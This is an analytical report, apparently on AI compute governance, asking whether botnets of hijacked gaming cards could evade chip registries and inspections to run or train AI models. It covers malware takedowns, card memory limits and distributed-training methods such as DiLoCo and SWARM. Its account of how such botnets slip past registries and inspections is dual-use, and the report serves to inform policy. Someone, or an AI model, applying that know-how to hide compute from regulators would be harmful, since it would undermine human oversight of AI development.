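Some proposals for controlling AI would require owners to register large collections of chips. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, would exempt clusters below 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of memory. An average gaming card has the computing power of 0.04 H100s, so an ordinary gaming PC has about 1/400 of the computing power set as the limit.

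The draft also treats chips as one cluster if they are networked to run work together, so a botnet of about 400 average gaming cards could be an illegal unregistered cluster. The rule would give prosecutors another charge against the operator, but it wouldn't help anyone find the cards.

Registering every gaming card wouldn't reveal which ones had been hijacked. Parshall distinguishes completeness, which means accounting for all the chips, from correctness, which means that the owners use them as declared. A complete registry could still list every hijacked card under an innocent gamer's name. The card would be at its registered address, and an inspector who looked only at the hardware would find nothing wrong.

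Random inspections would also achieve less against a botnet than against a hidden training run at fixed sites. Parshall considers a run at about 130 sites with 16 chips each, among some 235,000 places that could host one. Fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the sites within two years. If a botnet had 20,000 of the world's 200 million cards, inspectors would have to examine about 30,000 gaming PCs to have the same chance of finding one infected card. The operator would lose only that card, although the inspectors might get a sample of the malware. Antivirus programs already examine far more PCs than this.

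### Internet providers and security companies

Whether the malware mines coins or runs an AI model, a botnet's PCs have to get instructions, and this contact is the most useful thing that outsiders can see. Many botnets find their control servers by looking up a domain name. If defenders take over the name, the infected PCs connect to the defenders' server, called a sinkhole, which records their internet addresses. Microsoft and the security company Bitsight did this to the Necurs botnet, according to Shadowserver's *Has the sun set on the Necurs botnet*. Shadowserver, a non-profit, sends daily reports of such addresses to network owners and national response teams.

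The internet provider can then work out which customer has the infected PC, but it has little reason to act. It would have to pay to contact and help the customer, while the malware mostly harms other people. Dutch providers notified or quarantined only about 10% of infected customers, although they said in a survey cited by *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012) that they notified every customer they knew to have an infection.

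Dutch providers later became some of the best in the world at cleaning up infected machines. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) assessed a Dutch system for sharing infection reports and ranked providers' networks in 60 countries. The Dutch networks were consistently among the ten or so cleanest. But cleanup was already getting faster before the system started, so the system may not be the reason.

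How an internet provider contacts customers about an infection greatly affects whether they remove it. Cetin and colleagues worked with a Dutch provider whose customers had devices infected by Mirai, malware that attacks equipment such as cameras and routers. Quarantining the customers' connections cleaned up 92% of the infections within 14 days, according to *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022). Sending only an email had no observable effect, according to a summary of the same work in *Am I Infected?* (2025). Losing an internet connection would also give PC owners a strong reason to remove malware, though PCs may be harder to clean than cameras.

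The steady-state rule gives a rough estimate of how much providers could shrink a botnet. Suppose infections normally last 30 days and quarantine ends them after ten. If providers quarantine 10% of infected customers, the average infection lasts 28 days and the botnet shrinks by 7%. If they quarantine 92%, the average falls to about 12 days and the botnet shrinks by 61%. The operator would then have to infect about two and a half times as many PCs a day to restore the botnet to its original size.

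Providers can do this only after someone has identified the control servers. Until then, an infected gaming PC is one of many PCs that exchange encrypted data with unfamiliar servers. The amount of data might reveal some kinds of AI work, but a small model that answers short questions needs to send and receive very little.

### What takedowns have achieved

Seizing the control servers can make a botnet useless at once, even if the malware stays on the PCs. Retadup is the most complete example. Avast found a flaw in how the malware communicated, and in July 2019 the French Gendarmerie replaced a control server with one that made the malware delete itself. Several thousand PCs connected to it in the first second. American authorities took down the servers in the United States, and by 8 July the operators had lost control of the botnet.

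Other takedowns have been less complete. ESET said its action against VictoryGate disrupted at least part of the operation. Many victims' computers still needed disinfecting a year after an international operation against Avalanche, a criminal network that served several kinds of malware, according to Shadowserver's *Avalanche year two, this time with Andromeda*. Such PCs no longer work for the original operator, but they often still have the weaknesses that let the malware in.

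Botnets without central servers are harder to stop. The PCs in Sality, a botnet active since at least 2003, passed instructions to one another. American and European authorities and the security company CrowdStrike disrupted it only at the end of August 2026, cutting off more than 15,000 computers (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). CrowdStrike called the operation its most complex botnet takedown ever.

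Mining botnets depend on a mining pool, an extra weakness that AI work would remove. *Cryptominers’ Anatomy* (Dahan, 2025) describes how the internet company Akamai got one campaign's central mining server banned from its pool. The ban cut the six-year-old campaign's income by 76%, from almost $50,000 a year to $12,000. The operation was small. Its banned server handled 3.3 million guesses a second, which about 570 desktop processors from 2018 could match. A smaller campaign recovered as soon as Akamai stopped interfering with it.

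Retadup lasted at least two years, the campaign that Akamai disrupted lasted six, and Sality lasted 23. A takedown is therefore a serious risk for an operator who needs the same botnet for years, but much less so for one who needs it for a month.

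## What fits in the memory of a gaming card

Most gaming cards have enough memory to run a small AI model, but far too little to train a useful one from scratch. Roughly 79% of them have at least 8 gigabytes (GB), and 8 GB is enough to hold a compressed model of up to about 12 billion parameters. With ordinary training, an 8 GB card has room for half a billion parameters at most. The fourth premise, that the work fits in the cards' memory, therefore holds for running small models and adapting them to a task, but not for much else.

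### Why the cards' memory doesn't add up

A million cards with 8 GB each have 8 million GB of memory, as much as 100,000 H100s, but they can't run a model that needs 80 GB the way a single machine with enough memory can. A language model consists of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. In most models, processing a token uses every parameter, so the chip has to read the whole model again for each token. Any parameters that don't fit in the card's memory have to come from somewhere slower.

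The table shows how long it takes to move 4.5 GB, the size of a compressed model with 8 billion parameters.

| Where the parameters are | Speed | Time to move 4.5 GB |
|---|---|---|
| An RTX 4060's own memory | 272 GB/s | 0.017 seconds |
| The PC's main memory, through the card's slot | 16 GB/s | 0.28 seconds |
| Another home, over a 100-megabit line | 0.0125 GB/s | 6 minutes |

Even a small overflow slows the model sharply. Suppose a model takes 9 GB and an RTX 4060 has room for 6.5 GB of it. If the whole model fitted, the card could produce about 30 tokens a second. Fetching the other 2.5 GB from main memory for each token cuts that to between five and six. It is usually faster to have the PC's processor run the part that doesn't fit. But the malware then also occupies the processor and several gigabytes of main memory, so the owner is more likely to notice.

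An operator could instead give each home a few of the model's layers, so that only intermediate results, not parameters, travel between homes. Home internet connections would then limit the speed of the computation.

### The rule for running a model

memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Developers often publish models with 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters then takes 16 GB, twice what a common gaming card has. Quantisation shrinks it by storing each parameter less precisely. One common format puts the parameters into groups of 32, stores a 16-bit scale for each group, and rounds each parameter to one of 16 levels, which takes 4 bits:

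(32 × 4 bits + 16 bits) ÷ 32 = 4.5 bits per parameter

The 8-billion model shrinks to 4.5 GB. Most models lose little quality at this precision.

Most of the working memory holds intermediate results for the tokens so far, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each of which stores two sets of 1,024 numbers per token, at 2 bytes per number. That takes about 131,000 bytes per token, and about half a gigabyte for a conversation of 4,000 tokens.

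Windows and the owner's programs also need some of the card's memory to draw the screen. If they take 1 GB and one conversation takes 0.5 GB, an 8 GB card has 6.5 GB left, enough for nearly 12 billion parameters at 4.5 bits each.

### The rule for training a model

Training needs much more memory because the computer must store several numbers for each parameter. One is the gradient, which indicates how a small change in the parameter would affect the model's error. Adam, the most widely used training algorithm, also keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, to calculate how far to adjust the parameter.

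| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The parameter in 16 bits, for fast calculation | 2 |
| Its gradient in 16 bits | 2 |
| A 32-bit copy of the parameter, so that rounding doesn't swallow small adjustments | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Dividing a card's memory by 16 bytes gives an upper limit on the number of parameters in a model it can train. The true limit is lower because training also has to store activations, the intermediate results used to calculate the gradients. The card can discard most activations and recalculate them when needed, but this takes about a third more computation.

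| Memory | Largest model to run, at 4.5 bits | Largest model to train, before activations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 12 billion parameters | 0.5 billion |
| 12 GB | 19 billion | 0.75 billion |
| 16 GB | 26 billion | 1 billion |
| 24 GB | 40 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 32 GB | 54 billion | 2 billion |
| 80 GB (H100) | 140 billion | 5 billion |

Storing each of the two averages in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the memory needed per parameter from 16 bytes to 10. An 8 GB card could then train a model with 0.8 billion parameters, which is still tiny for a language model.

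A single hijacked card probably wouldn't stay infected long enough to train even the half-billion-parameter model. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, or 10 billion tokens for this model, which takes 3 × 10^19 operations. An RTX 4060 running at 30% of its peak would need 39 days of continuous work, or about 230 days at four hours a day, but an infection probably lasts a few weeks. Any larger model would have to be split across cards. The weights, gradients and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model alone, at 16 bytes per parameter, would fill sixteen 8 GB cards.

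### How much memory gamers' cards have

The memory table in Valve's Steam survey is unreliable, and its figures have swung widely over the past year. The figures below come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070*, tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) and HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026).

| Memory | November 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
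|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 33.36% | 25.32% | 35.01% |
| 12 GB | 19.22% | 12.88% | 20.81% |
| 16 GB | 8.13% | 25.90% | 17.07% |
| 24 GB | – | 5.43% | 2.32% |

Gamers can't have bought that many 16 GB cards in eight months and then got rid of a third of them in four. In February 2026 Valve admitted that it had misreported the memory of some cards. It also said that it would report the graphics chip with the most memory in PCs that have more than one, according to Tom's Hardware. Graphics chips built into a processor use main memory, so a laptop with an 8 GB gaming chip could have been counted in the 16 GB group. HotHardware suspected in the summer that integrated graphics, or main memory mistaken for VRAM, had inflated that group.

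Figures for individual card models support this suspicion. TweakTown's July list of the 30 most common discrete cards covers 59% of all machines on Steam. The 8 GB models on the list add up to about 25% of machines. Valve's memory table gave the same share for all 8 GB cards that month, even though that total should also include the rarer models missing from the list. The 16 GB models on the list add up to about 7%, against nearly 26% in the memory table. July's headline result, that a majority of gamers had at least 10 GB, was probably wrong.

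The estimate below therefore starts from the card models, with memory sizes and peak rates from the manufacturers' specifications. The RTX 5060 Ti comes with 8 or 16 GB and Steam doesn't separate the two, so the estimate splits its share evenly between them. The list has no cards with 24 GB or more, so for these the estimate uses the 2.32% from November's memory table and adds a little for the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. It assumes the remaining cards resemble those on the list.

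| Minimum memory | Share of gaming cards | Share of their FLOP/s | Cards in a botnet of 20,000 | H100-equivalents on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 100% | 20,000 | 800 |
| 8 GB | 79% | 94% | 15,800 | 750 |
| 12 GB | 34% | 60% | 6,800 | 480 |
| 16 GB | 14% | 37% | 2,800 | 300 |
| 24 GB | 3% | 10% | 600 | 80 |

As a job's memory requirement rises, the available FLOP/s fall more slowly than the number of usable cards, because faster cards usually have more memory. A job that needs 16 GB rules out six cards in seven, but the remaining cards still provide more than a third of the computing power.

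The 16 GB row is the least certain. If November's memory table is right, the row's share of cards is about 23% rather than 14%. But two recent AMD models, the RX 9070 XT and RX 9060 XT, supply about a third of the row's FLOP/s, and AI software generally runs better on Nvidia cards, so the 37% is probably too high.

### Workstations and shared memory

Workstation cards, which few gamers own, are the main exception to these limits. By the same rules, a 48 GB card can run a model of about 83 billion parameters, and a 96 GB card can run one of about 168 billion.

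Some computers have unified memory, which the processor and graphics chip share. These include Apple's Macs and PCs with AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips, which can have up to 128 GB. Such machines can hold large models but read them slowly. The AMD chips read about 256 GB/s, so a 70-billion-parameter model of 39 GB would produce six to seven tokens a second. An operator who wanted to run the largest possible models would look for these machines rather than the fastest gaming cards.

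### Why FLOP/s misleads

When a card serves one user, it spends most of its time reading parameters. An RTX 3060 reads 360 GB/s from its own memory, so with a 4.5 GB model:

360 GB/s ÷ 4.5 GB per token = 80 tokens a second at most

Generating 80 tokens a second takes only 1.3 trillion FLOP/s, about 5% of the card's peak. The newer RTX 4060 has a higher peak, 30 trillion FLOP/s against 25 trillion, but it generates at most 60 tokens a second because it reads memory at only 272 GB/s.

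An H100 reads its memory at 3,350 GB/s, about 12 times as fast as an RTX 4060, but its peak computing rate is 33 times as high. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore understates how well gaming cards perform when serving a single user, although few people would run an H100 for just one user.

Batching lets the card use more of its arithmetic. The card reads each layer once and applies it to several conversations, so one pass through the model produces a token for each of them. Every conversation needs its own working memory, though, which the card also has to read. With the 8-billion model loaded and 1 GB set aside for the screen, an 8 GB card has 2.5 GB left for conversations. For an RTX 4060, the upper limits are:

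| Conversations at once | Length of each | Tokens per second in total | Fraction of peak FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 tokens | 54 | 3% |
| 4 | 4,000 tokens | 165 | 9% |
| 19 | 1,000 tokens | 740 | 39% |

The 30% of peak assumed in earlier examples is therefore realistic for running a model only if the operator runs many short jobs at once. Long conversations fill the card's memory before it can reach that rate, and the limit is closer to 10%. Jobs with long inputs and short outputs, such as sorting documents, use a higher share of peak because the model can process all the tokens of an input together.

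Large batches also restore the H100's advantage. With the same model loaded, it has room for about 140 conversations of 4,000 tokens each and could produce about 6,000 tokens a second, the same output as 37 RTX 4060s.

### Why mining is a poor guide

Mining needs much less memory than most AI work. Basu found that mining on the Pearl network took 2.7 to 3.7 GB and kept the arithmetic units 95% to 100% busy while using less than 30% of the memory's read bandwidth. Basu expects AI models working on matrices of the same size to take 16 to 40 GB and use 60% to 80% of the bandwidth. A 4 GB card could therefore have enough memory to mine Pearl, but it could run only a very small language model.

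Basu also concludes that all 8,012 workers in the sample could run AI models, but bases this on each chip's generation, not its memory. A quarter of the workers ran at the speed of an RTX 3060 to 3070. Most cards in that range have 8 GB of memory, so they could run small models but not the jobs that need 16 to 40 GB.

Ethereum mining is slightly better evidence because its speed depended on memory speed, as does the speed of running a model for one user. But a card needed only enough memory to hold the mining puzzle's data file, which was about 5 GB by 2022. Past mining therefore gives little evidence about whether hijacked cards can hold a useful model.

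### Whether smaller models solve the problem

The memory needed for a given ability keeps falling, but quantisation has already delivered most of its savings. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4.5 made models 3.6 times smaller. Going down to 2 bits would little more than halve their size again, and quality usually drops sharply below 3 bits.

Adapter fine-tuning helps more. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains small additions to it. A typical table of parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. A common kind of adapter adds two narrow tables with 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1% as many. Across the whole model, such adapters have about 42 million parameters, which take up 0.7 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. The compressed model takes up another 4.5 GB, so an 8 GB card has just enough room left to train on short texts.

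An RTX 4060 running at 30% of its peak could train an adapter on 10 million tokens in about ten hours, or two and a half days at four hours a day. A hijacked card could finish before its owner noticed. An adapter can teach a model a style, a format or a narrow task, but it adds little general ability.

The strongest part of the reply is that small models are improving. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) compared over 5,000 open models, which anyone can download, and found that the size needed to score 35% on a benchmark had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri argues that models under 30 billion parameters on consumer hardware are already enough for many disinformation and fraud campaigns, but concedes that developers may have tuned some models to the benchmarks. The best score was 52%, so the tenfold fall applies to a middling level of ability. A model with 30 billion parameters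 takes 17 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter, which is too much for the great majority of gaming cards.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that run on a single top gaming card matched the most capable models from six to twelve months earlier. Its example was an RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory. The lag behind the most capable models is presumably longer for the 8 GB cards that would make up much of a botnet.

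OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released the same month, can run on a more common card because it fits in 16 GB of memory. It has 21 billion parameters and performed about as well on common benchmarks as o3-mini, which OpenAI had launched that January. The card reads only 3.6 billion of the parameters for each token, so the model runs much faster than its size suggests. But the card still has to hold all 21 billion, because the next token may need different ones. By the estimate above, about one gaming card in seven has enough memory.

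Small models will probably keep improving, which would make the cards in a botnet more useful. But a model that fits on a hijacked card also fits on one the operator could buy in a shop, so as long as each card works alone, a botnet lets its operator run more copies of a small model but doesn't give them access to a more capable one.

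## What home internet connections allow

Home internet connections are fast enough for hijacked cards to run separate copies of a small model, or to train one together if the whole model fits on each card. Splitting a larger model across homes takes about 16 times the upload speed of an average American connection, unless the machines very heavily compress the data they send. The fifth premise, that home connections can carry the coordination between machines, therefore holds for models that fit on one card, but for larger models it depends on recent methods that nobody has shown working on thousands of gaming PCs.

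### Home speeds

In April 2026, the average American connection downloaded at 310 megabits per second (Mbps) and uploaded at 57 Mbps, according to Ookla speed-test figures cited in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The Chinese averages were 207 and 47 Mbps. There are eight bits in a byte, so a home uploading at 57 Mbps sends about 7 megabytes a second. An RTX 4060 reads that much data from its own memory in 26 millionths of a second.

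Another testing site, SpeedOf.Me, reports lower American medians for the first half of 2026, at 143.5 Mbps for downloads and 38.5 Mbps for uploads. Its worldwide median download speed is 33.9 Mbps. At an upload speed of 38.5 Mbps, every upload time below would be about 50% longer.

Most homes still use cable, DSL or mobile connections, which give most of their capacity to downloads, so uploads are slower. Machines that train a model together send roughly as much data as they receive, so upload speed limits how fast they can train it. Uploading at full speed for four hours a day would also use about 100 gigabytes (GB) of data daily and would probably make the owner's video calls stutter.

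The table ranks four kinds of work by how much each home has to upload. It assumes an RTX 4060 that runs at 30% of its peak when training and generates 740 tokens a second, its upper limit for many short jobs.

| Work | What the home uploads | Upload speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| Running separate copies of a model | Finished text | 0.02 Mbps |
| Reinforcement learning | Attempts at problems, as text | 0.02 Mbps |
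| Training a model of half a billion parameters on each card and averaging | A compressed update every half hour | 1 Mbps on average |
| Training one 8-billion-parameter model split across 32 homes | Intermediate results for every token | 900 Mbps |

### Separate copies of a small model

A PC that runs its own copy of a model needs the connection mainly to download the model. Sending a 5 GB model to 100,000 machines means transferring 500 terabytes. Each home could download its copy in about two minutes at 310 Mbps, or 20 minutes at the worldwide median speed. A single server with a 1,000 Mbps line would take 46 days to send all the copies.

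Sending 5 GB to each card would cost the operator money but would not be a serious obstacle, since game companies routinely send larger files to more people. A botnet of 20,000 cards would need 100 TB at the start. Replacing the 670 cards it loses each day would take another 3.4 TB a day, an average of about 310 Mbps.

### Attempts for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Any number of machines can produce attempts separately, while a few well-equipped servers adjust the model's parameters. This suits home connections, which download faster than they upload, because each machine uploads only text and downloads the large files, which are new versions of the model. A compressed 8-billion-parameter model takes about two minutes to download.

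In a common variant, the machines can use a version of the model that is two to five steps old instead of the latest one, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Volunteers have supplied this kind of work for years. In the Leela Chess Zero project, their PCs played huge numbers of chess games while a central server trained the model, according to Ryabinin and Gusev's *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (2020).

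The largest such run with a language model is INTELLECT-2, by the company Prime Intellect. More than 800 nodes (separate machines or groups of machines) helped improve a model with 32 billion parameters. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the model takes up 18 GB, which is more memory than about 97% of gaming cards have. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) mentions later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the cause is unclear.

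A botnet could do only part of this work. The machines producing attempts for INTELLECT-2 supplied four times as much computing power as those training it. At that ratio, hijacked cards doing the work of 100 H100s would need about 25 real H100s for the training.

### Training together with few exchanges

In the ordinary method of joint training, data parallelism, each machine holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the data. After every step, the machines average their gradients so that all copies change in the same way. For a model with a billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, one exchange takes:

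2 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 57 Mbps = 280 seconds to upload

A training run can have tens of thousands of steps. If a machine compresses its update a hundredfold, the upload takes about 3 seconds. Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters at 60 Mbps would take eight days per exchange and 5,000 years for the whole run.

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", makes the exchanges much rarer. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a cycle with these steps:

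1. Every worker (a machine or a group of machines) starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each worker trains alone on its own data for hundreds of steps.
3. It subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, which gives a single update covering all those steps.
4. The workers average their updates.
5. A second training algorithm applies the average to the shared model. It uses momentum, which means that it also carries forward part of the earlier updates.
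6. Each worker receives the new shared model and starts again.

In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of data and computing. DiLoCo therefore did slightly better with a five-hundredth of the communication, though the largest model in the study had only 400 million parameters.

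The cycle still produces a burst of traffic at each exchange, and the workers stand idle until it ends. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) had the workers exchange a few layers at a time, continue training while the data travelled, and send 4 bits per parameter. For a billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens, this cut the data exchanged from 441 TB to 1.1 TB with no loss of quality. The experiments went up to 4 billion parameters but used just two copies of the model, each on a group of chips linked by fast connections.

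In a simulation, the streaming method needed 1,000 to 5,000 Mbps to keep groups of data-centre chips busy 95% of the time. Home graphics cards would need less bandwidth because they take longer to finish each step. Two cards with the speed of an RTX 4060, and enough memory, would take about four months to complete the billion-parameter run. Spread over that time, 1.1 TB averages less than 1 Mbps.

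For models that fit on common cards, the home connection is no longer the main limit. A 4-bit update for half a billion parameters, the limit for an 8 GB card, takes 35 seconds to upload. A card that exchanges updates every half hour therefore spends about 2% of its time uploading.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the streaming method with only one of its three changes, letting workers continue computing while the data travel. At low bandwidth, this hardly increased the time workers spent computing. Without the exchange of a few layers at a time, training also became unstable and failed after about 500 to 900 steps.

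The most relevant successor for PCs that come and go is Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Its workers never wait for one another. A central program collects updates from whichever workers are ready and, once it has a minimum number, waits briefly for a few more. It gives more weight to updates from workers that have processed more data. When a stalled worker returns, it picks up the changes it missed.

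In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, dividing the chips among 16 such workers raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand of Google's own AI chips. A gaming PC whose owner comes back once a day interrupts the work about 365 times as often as one of the simulated chips.

### Splitting one model across homes

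The methods above require each worker to hold the whole model. The alternative is to give each home a few layers and pass the intermediate results along a chain. In Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, the result for one token is 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at 2 bytes each. So:

57 Mbps ÷ (8,192 numbers × 16 bits) = 435 tokens a second

That limit applies to all conversations passing through one home combined. A single conversation is much slower, because the next token can't start until the previous one has gone through the whole chain. A model with 70 billion parameters, compressed to 39 GB, needs seven 8 GB cards. With RTX 4060s and a delay of 30 milliseconds between homes, each token takes almost 0.4 seconds, or a little under three tokens a second. Reading a 4,000-token document adds at least nine seconds.

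Petals, which Borzunov and colleagues described in 2023, runs trained models across volunteers' machines. It generated about one token a second on consumer GPUs with BLOOM, a model of 176 billion parameters. This is the clearest case of pooled gaming cards running a model too large for any one of them, but Petals is too slow for most uses that need long answers quickly.

Training is harder because each home in the middle of the chain has to upload twice per token, once to pass results forward and once to pass gradients back. If an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers is split so that each home holds one layer, its results are half as large as Covenant-72B's, so the limit is again 435 tokens a second. At that rate, an RTX 4060 runs at about 2% of its peak speed.

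#### Learning@home

Ryabinin and Gusev designed Learning@home, one of the first systems for training large models on ordinary PCs. It uses a mixture of experts, a model made up of many small networks of which only a few process any given input. Each PC holds some of the experts. A program sends each input to the four experts that seem best suited to it and averages the outputs of those that respond. Because hundreds of inputs travel at once, a PC can work on one while others are still on their way.

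The design assumed a thousand to a million home PCs, each with 2 to 12 GB of graphics memory. It also assumed that 5% to 20% of the PCs would fail at least once a day, and that upload speeds would be 100 Mbps, nearly twice the American average six years later.

In far smaller tests, four GTX 1080 gaming cards kept almost the same speed when the researchers added delays of nearly 200 milliseconds, and a small language model trained successfully even though a tenth of the requests failed. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) later noted that the tested system needs at least 1,000 Mbps and works only with certain kinds of model.

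Ryabinin and Gusev warned that an attacker could use a hacked machine's computing power unnoticed, "much the same way that botnets are currently used to mine cryptocurrencies". They also worried that hackers could take over legitimate projects. The idea is therefore at least six years old, but they did not estimate how much an attacker could gain.

#### SWARM and the advantage of larger models

SWARM, the later system, relies on calculation growing faster than data transfer as models get larger. Doubling the width of a model's layers requires about four times as much calculation per token but only twice as much data at each boundary. The cards then spend longer calculating for every megabyte they send, so a slow connection matters less.

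SWARM also replaces the fixed chain with groups of machines, where every machine in a group holds a copy of the same layers. Each batch of data takes its own route through the groups, and faster machines get more of the work. If a machine disappears, the one before it sends the batch to another machine in the same group. A machine can move to a group that has become too small by downloading that group's parameters.

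Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model on T4 chips with connections below 200 Mbps. The model had a billion distinct parameters, but its layers reused them, so it worked like a model of about 13 billion. The T4 is a data-centre chip, but its modest power and 16 GB of memory make the result relevant to gaming cards. The machines were cheap cloud servers that the provider could take back at any time, so they imitated unreliable PCs fairly well. However, their connections could be more than three times as fast as a home's upload.

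#### Pluralis

The company Pluralis shrinks the intermediate results themselves by restricting each layer's output to a small set of possible directions, so a machine can describe the output with far fewer numbers. According to Epoch AI, this reduces the data up to a hundredfold, and Pluralis has used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Pluralis also trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a network of volunteers. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* describes how the company's software handles unreliable nodes and mixed hardware on slow connections.

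With a hundredfold reduction, the connection in the 32-home example could carry 43,500 tokens a second, but an RTX 4060 at 30% of its peak can process only about 6,900. The card would again be the limit, as it is when each card trains its own copy.

### Gaming cards or data-centre servers

The phrase "trained over the internet" suggests people at home with gaming PCs, but in the best-documented runs the participants were data-centre servers.

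| Run or experiment | Largest model | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Learning@home, 2020 | Small test models | Four gaming cards in one test, three cloud chips in another |
| SWARM, 2023 | 1 billion distinct parameters | Cloud servers with T4 chips |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 nodes with 8 H100s each |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 2025 | 4 billion | Two groups of data-centre chips |
| Pluralis, 2025 | 7.5 billion | Volunteers' mixed hardware |
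| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at a time with at least 8 B200s each |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens with participants who could join and leave freely. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in the usual way on almost twice as many tokens. INTELLECT-1 had scored only 32.7% on the same test, and guessing would give 25%.

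Participants in Covenant-72B trained for 20 minutes at a time, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to the model, rounded to 2 bits each, and saved the rest for later rounds. This made each update 146 times smaller. Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges took 70 seconds, so the chips were calculating 94.5% of the time.

That speed is hard to reconcile with the connections in the paper, 500 Mbps down and 110 Mbps up. After compression, each participant still had to upload about 2 GB per round and download about 38 GB from the other 19. The download alone would take ten minutes at 500 Mbps. Perhaps the connection speeds were for each chip, not each participant. An average American home would need nearly five minutes for the upload and 16 for the download. With a thousand participants, each would download 2 TB per round unless a server did the averaging.

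Each participant also had far more hardware than a gamer. Twenty groups of eight B200s have the nominal computing power of roughly 400 H100s, or 10,000 average gaming cards. Training a single copy of the model takes about 1.2 TB of memory, as much as 145 cards with 8 GB each. Even one of its 80 layers would take 14 GB, so most gaming cards couldn't be used in a chain where each home holds a whole layer.

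The Pluralis volunteer run is closer to a botnet because no participant had to hold the whole model. But volunteers can contribute rented servers as well as home PCs, as Covenant-72B shows, so the run does not prove that it ran on gaming cards.

### Whether better methods remove the limits

Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no fundamental technical obstacle remains to training AI models on volunteers' computers, even though internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those within a data centre. Pluralis has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but recent evidence supports part of it. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of computation used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest AI models. It expects methods such as heavier compression to allow much larger runs.

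Epoch AI is more doubtful that such projects can gather enough hardware. By the end of 2025, the projects' largest runs had used about a thousandth of the computing behind the largest models. As one guide to how far they could grow, Epoch AI multiplies Folding@home's peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s by 100 days, which gives 2 × 10^25 operations, similar to the amount used for GPT-4. This figure is too high for gaming PCs because the peak overstates how many machines were running at once. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying Folding@home's raw FLOP/s to AI and call for a precise estimate of what pooled consumer GPUs could do.

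Rahman models much larger training runs over ordinary internet connections and finds them feasible, but nearly all the nodes in that model hold 16 or more data-centre chips. A gaming PC has one card, and this causes problems a faster connection wouldn't solve.

#### Too many small copies

The memory limits of a single card still apply with DiLoCo and its successors. Ten thousand 8 GB cards that average their updates together produce one model of at most half a billion parameters. DiLoCo also keeps a second copy of the parameters, which leaves less room on the card, although a PC can store most of the extra data in main memory.

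Averaging also wastes work, because copies that train separately drift apart. Epoch AI estimates that training on eight nodes takes 1.5 times as much computing as training in one place (about 67% efficiency), and that 10,000 nodes would take about six times as much (about 17%). The estimate for 10,000 nodes is an untested extrapolation that multiplies the computing needed by 1.5 for each eightfold increase in nodes.

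For gaming cards, even 17% may be optimistic. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging raised prediction error most in small models. With eight copies, the error of a model with 2.4 billion parameters was 1.1% higher than with ordinary training. The increase was 1.7% for a model with 550 million parameters, about the largest that an 8 GB card can train, and 3.9% for one with 35 million.

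Adding copies also brings little benefit after a point. In the original DiLoCo experiments, going from 8 to 64 workers used eight times as much computation but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Training a small model also takes too little work to divide among many machines. Ten thousand RTX 4060s at 30% of their peak could process the 10 billion tokens recommended for a half-billion-parameter model in under six minutes, which is too short for the long separate stretches of training that DiLoCo depends on. The operator could train on far more data, but the model would still be small.

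#### PCs that leave or send bad results

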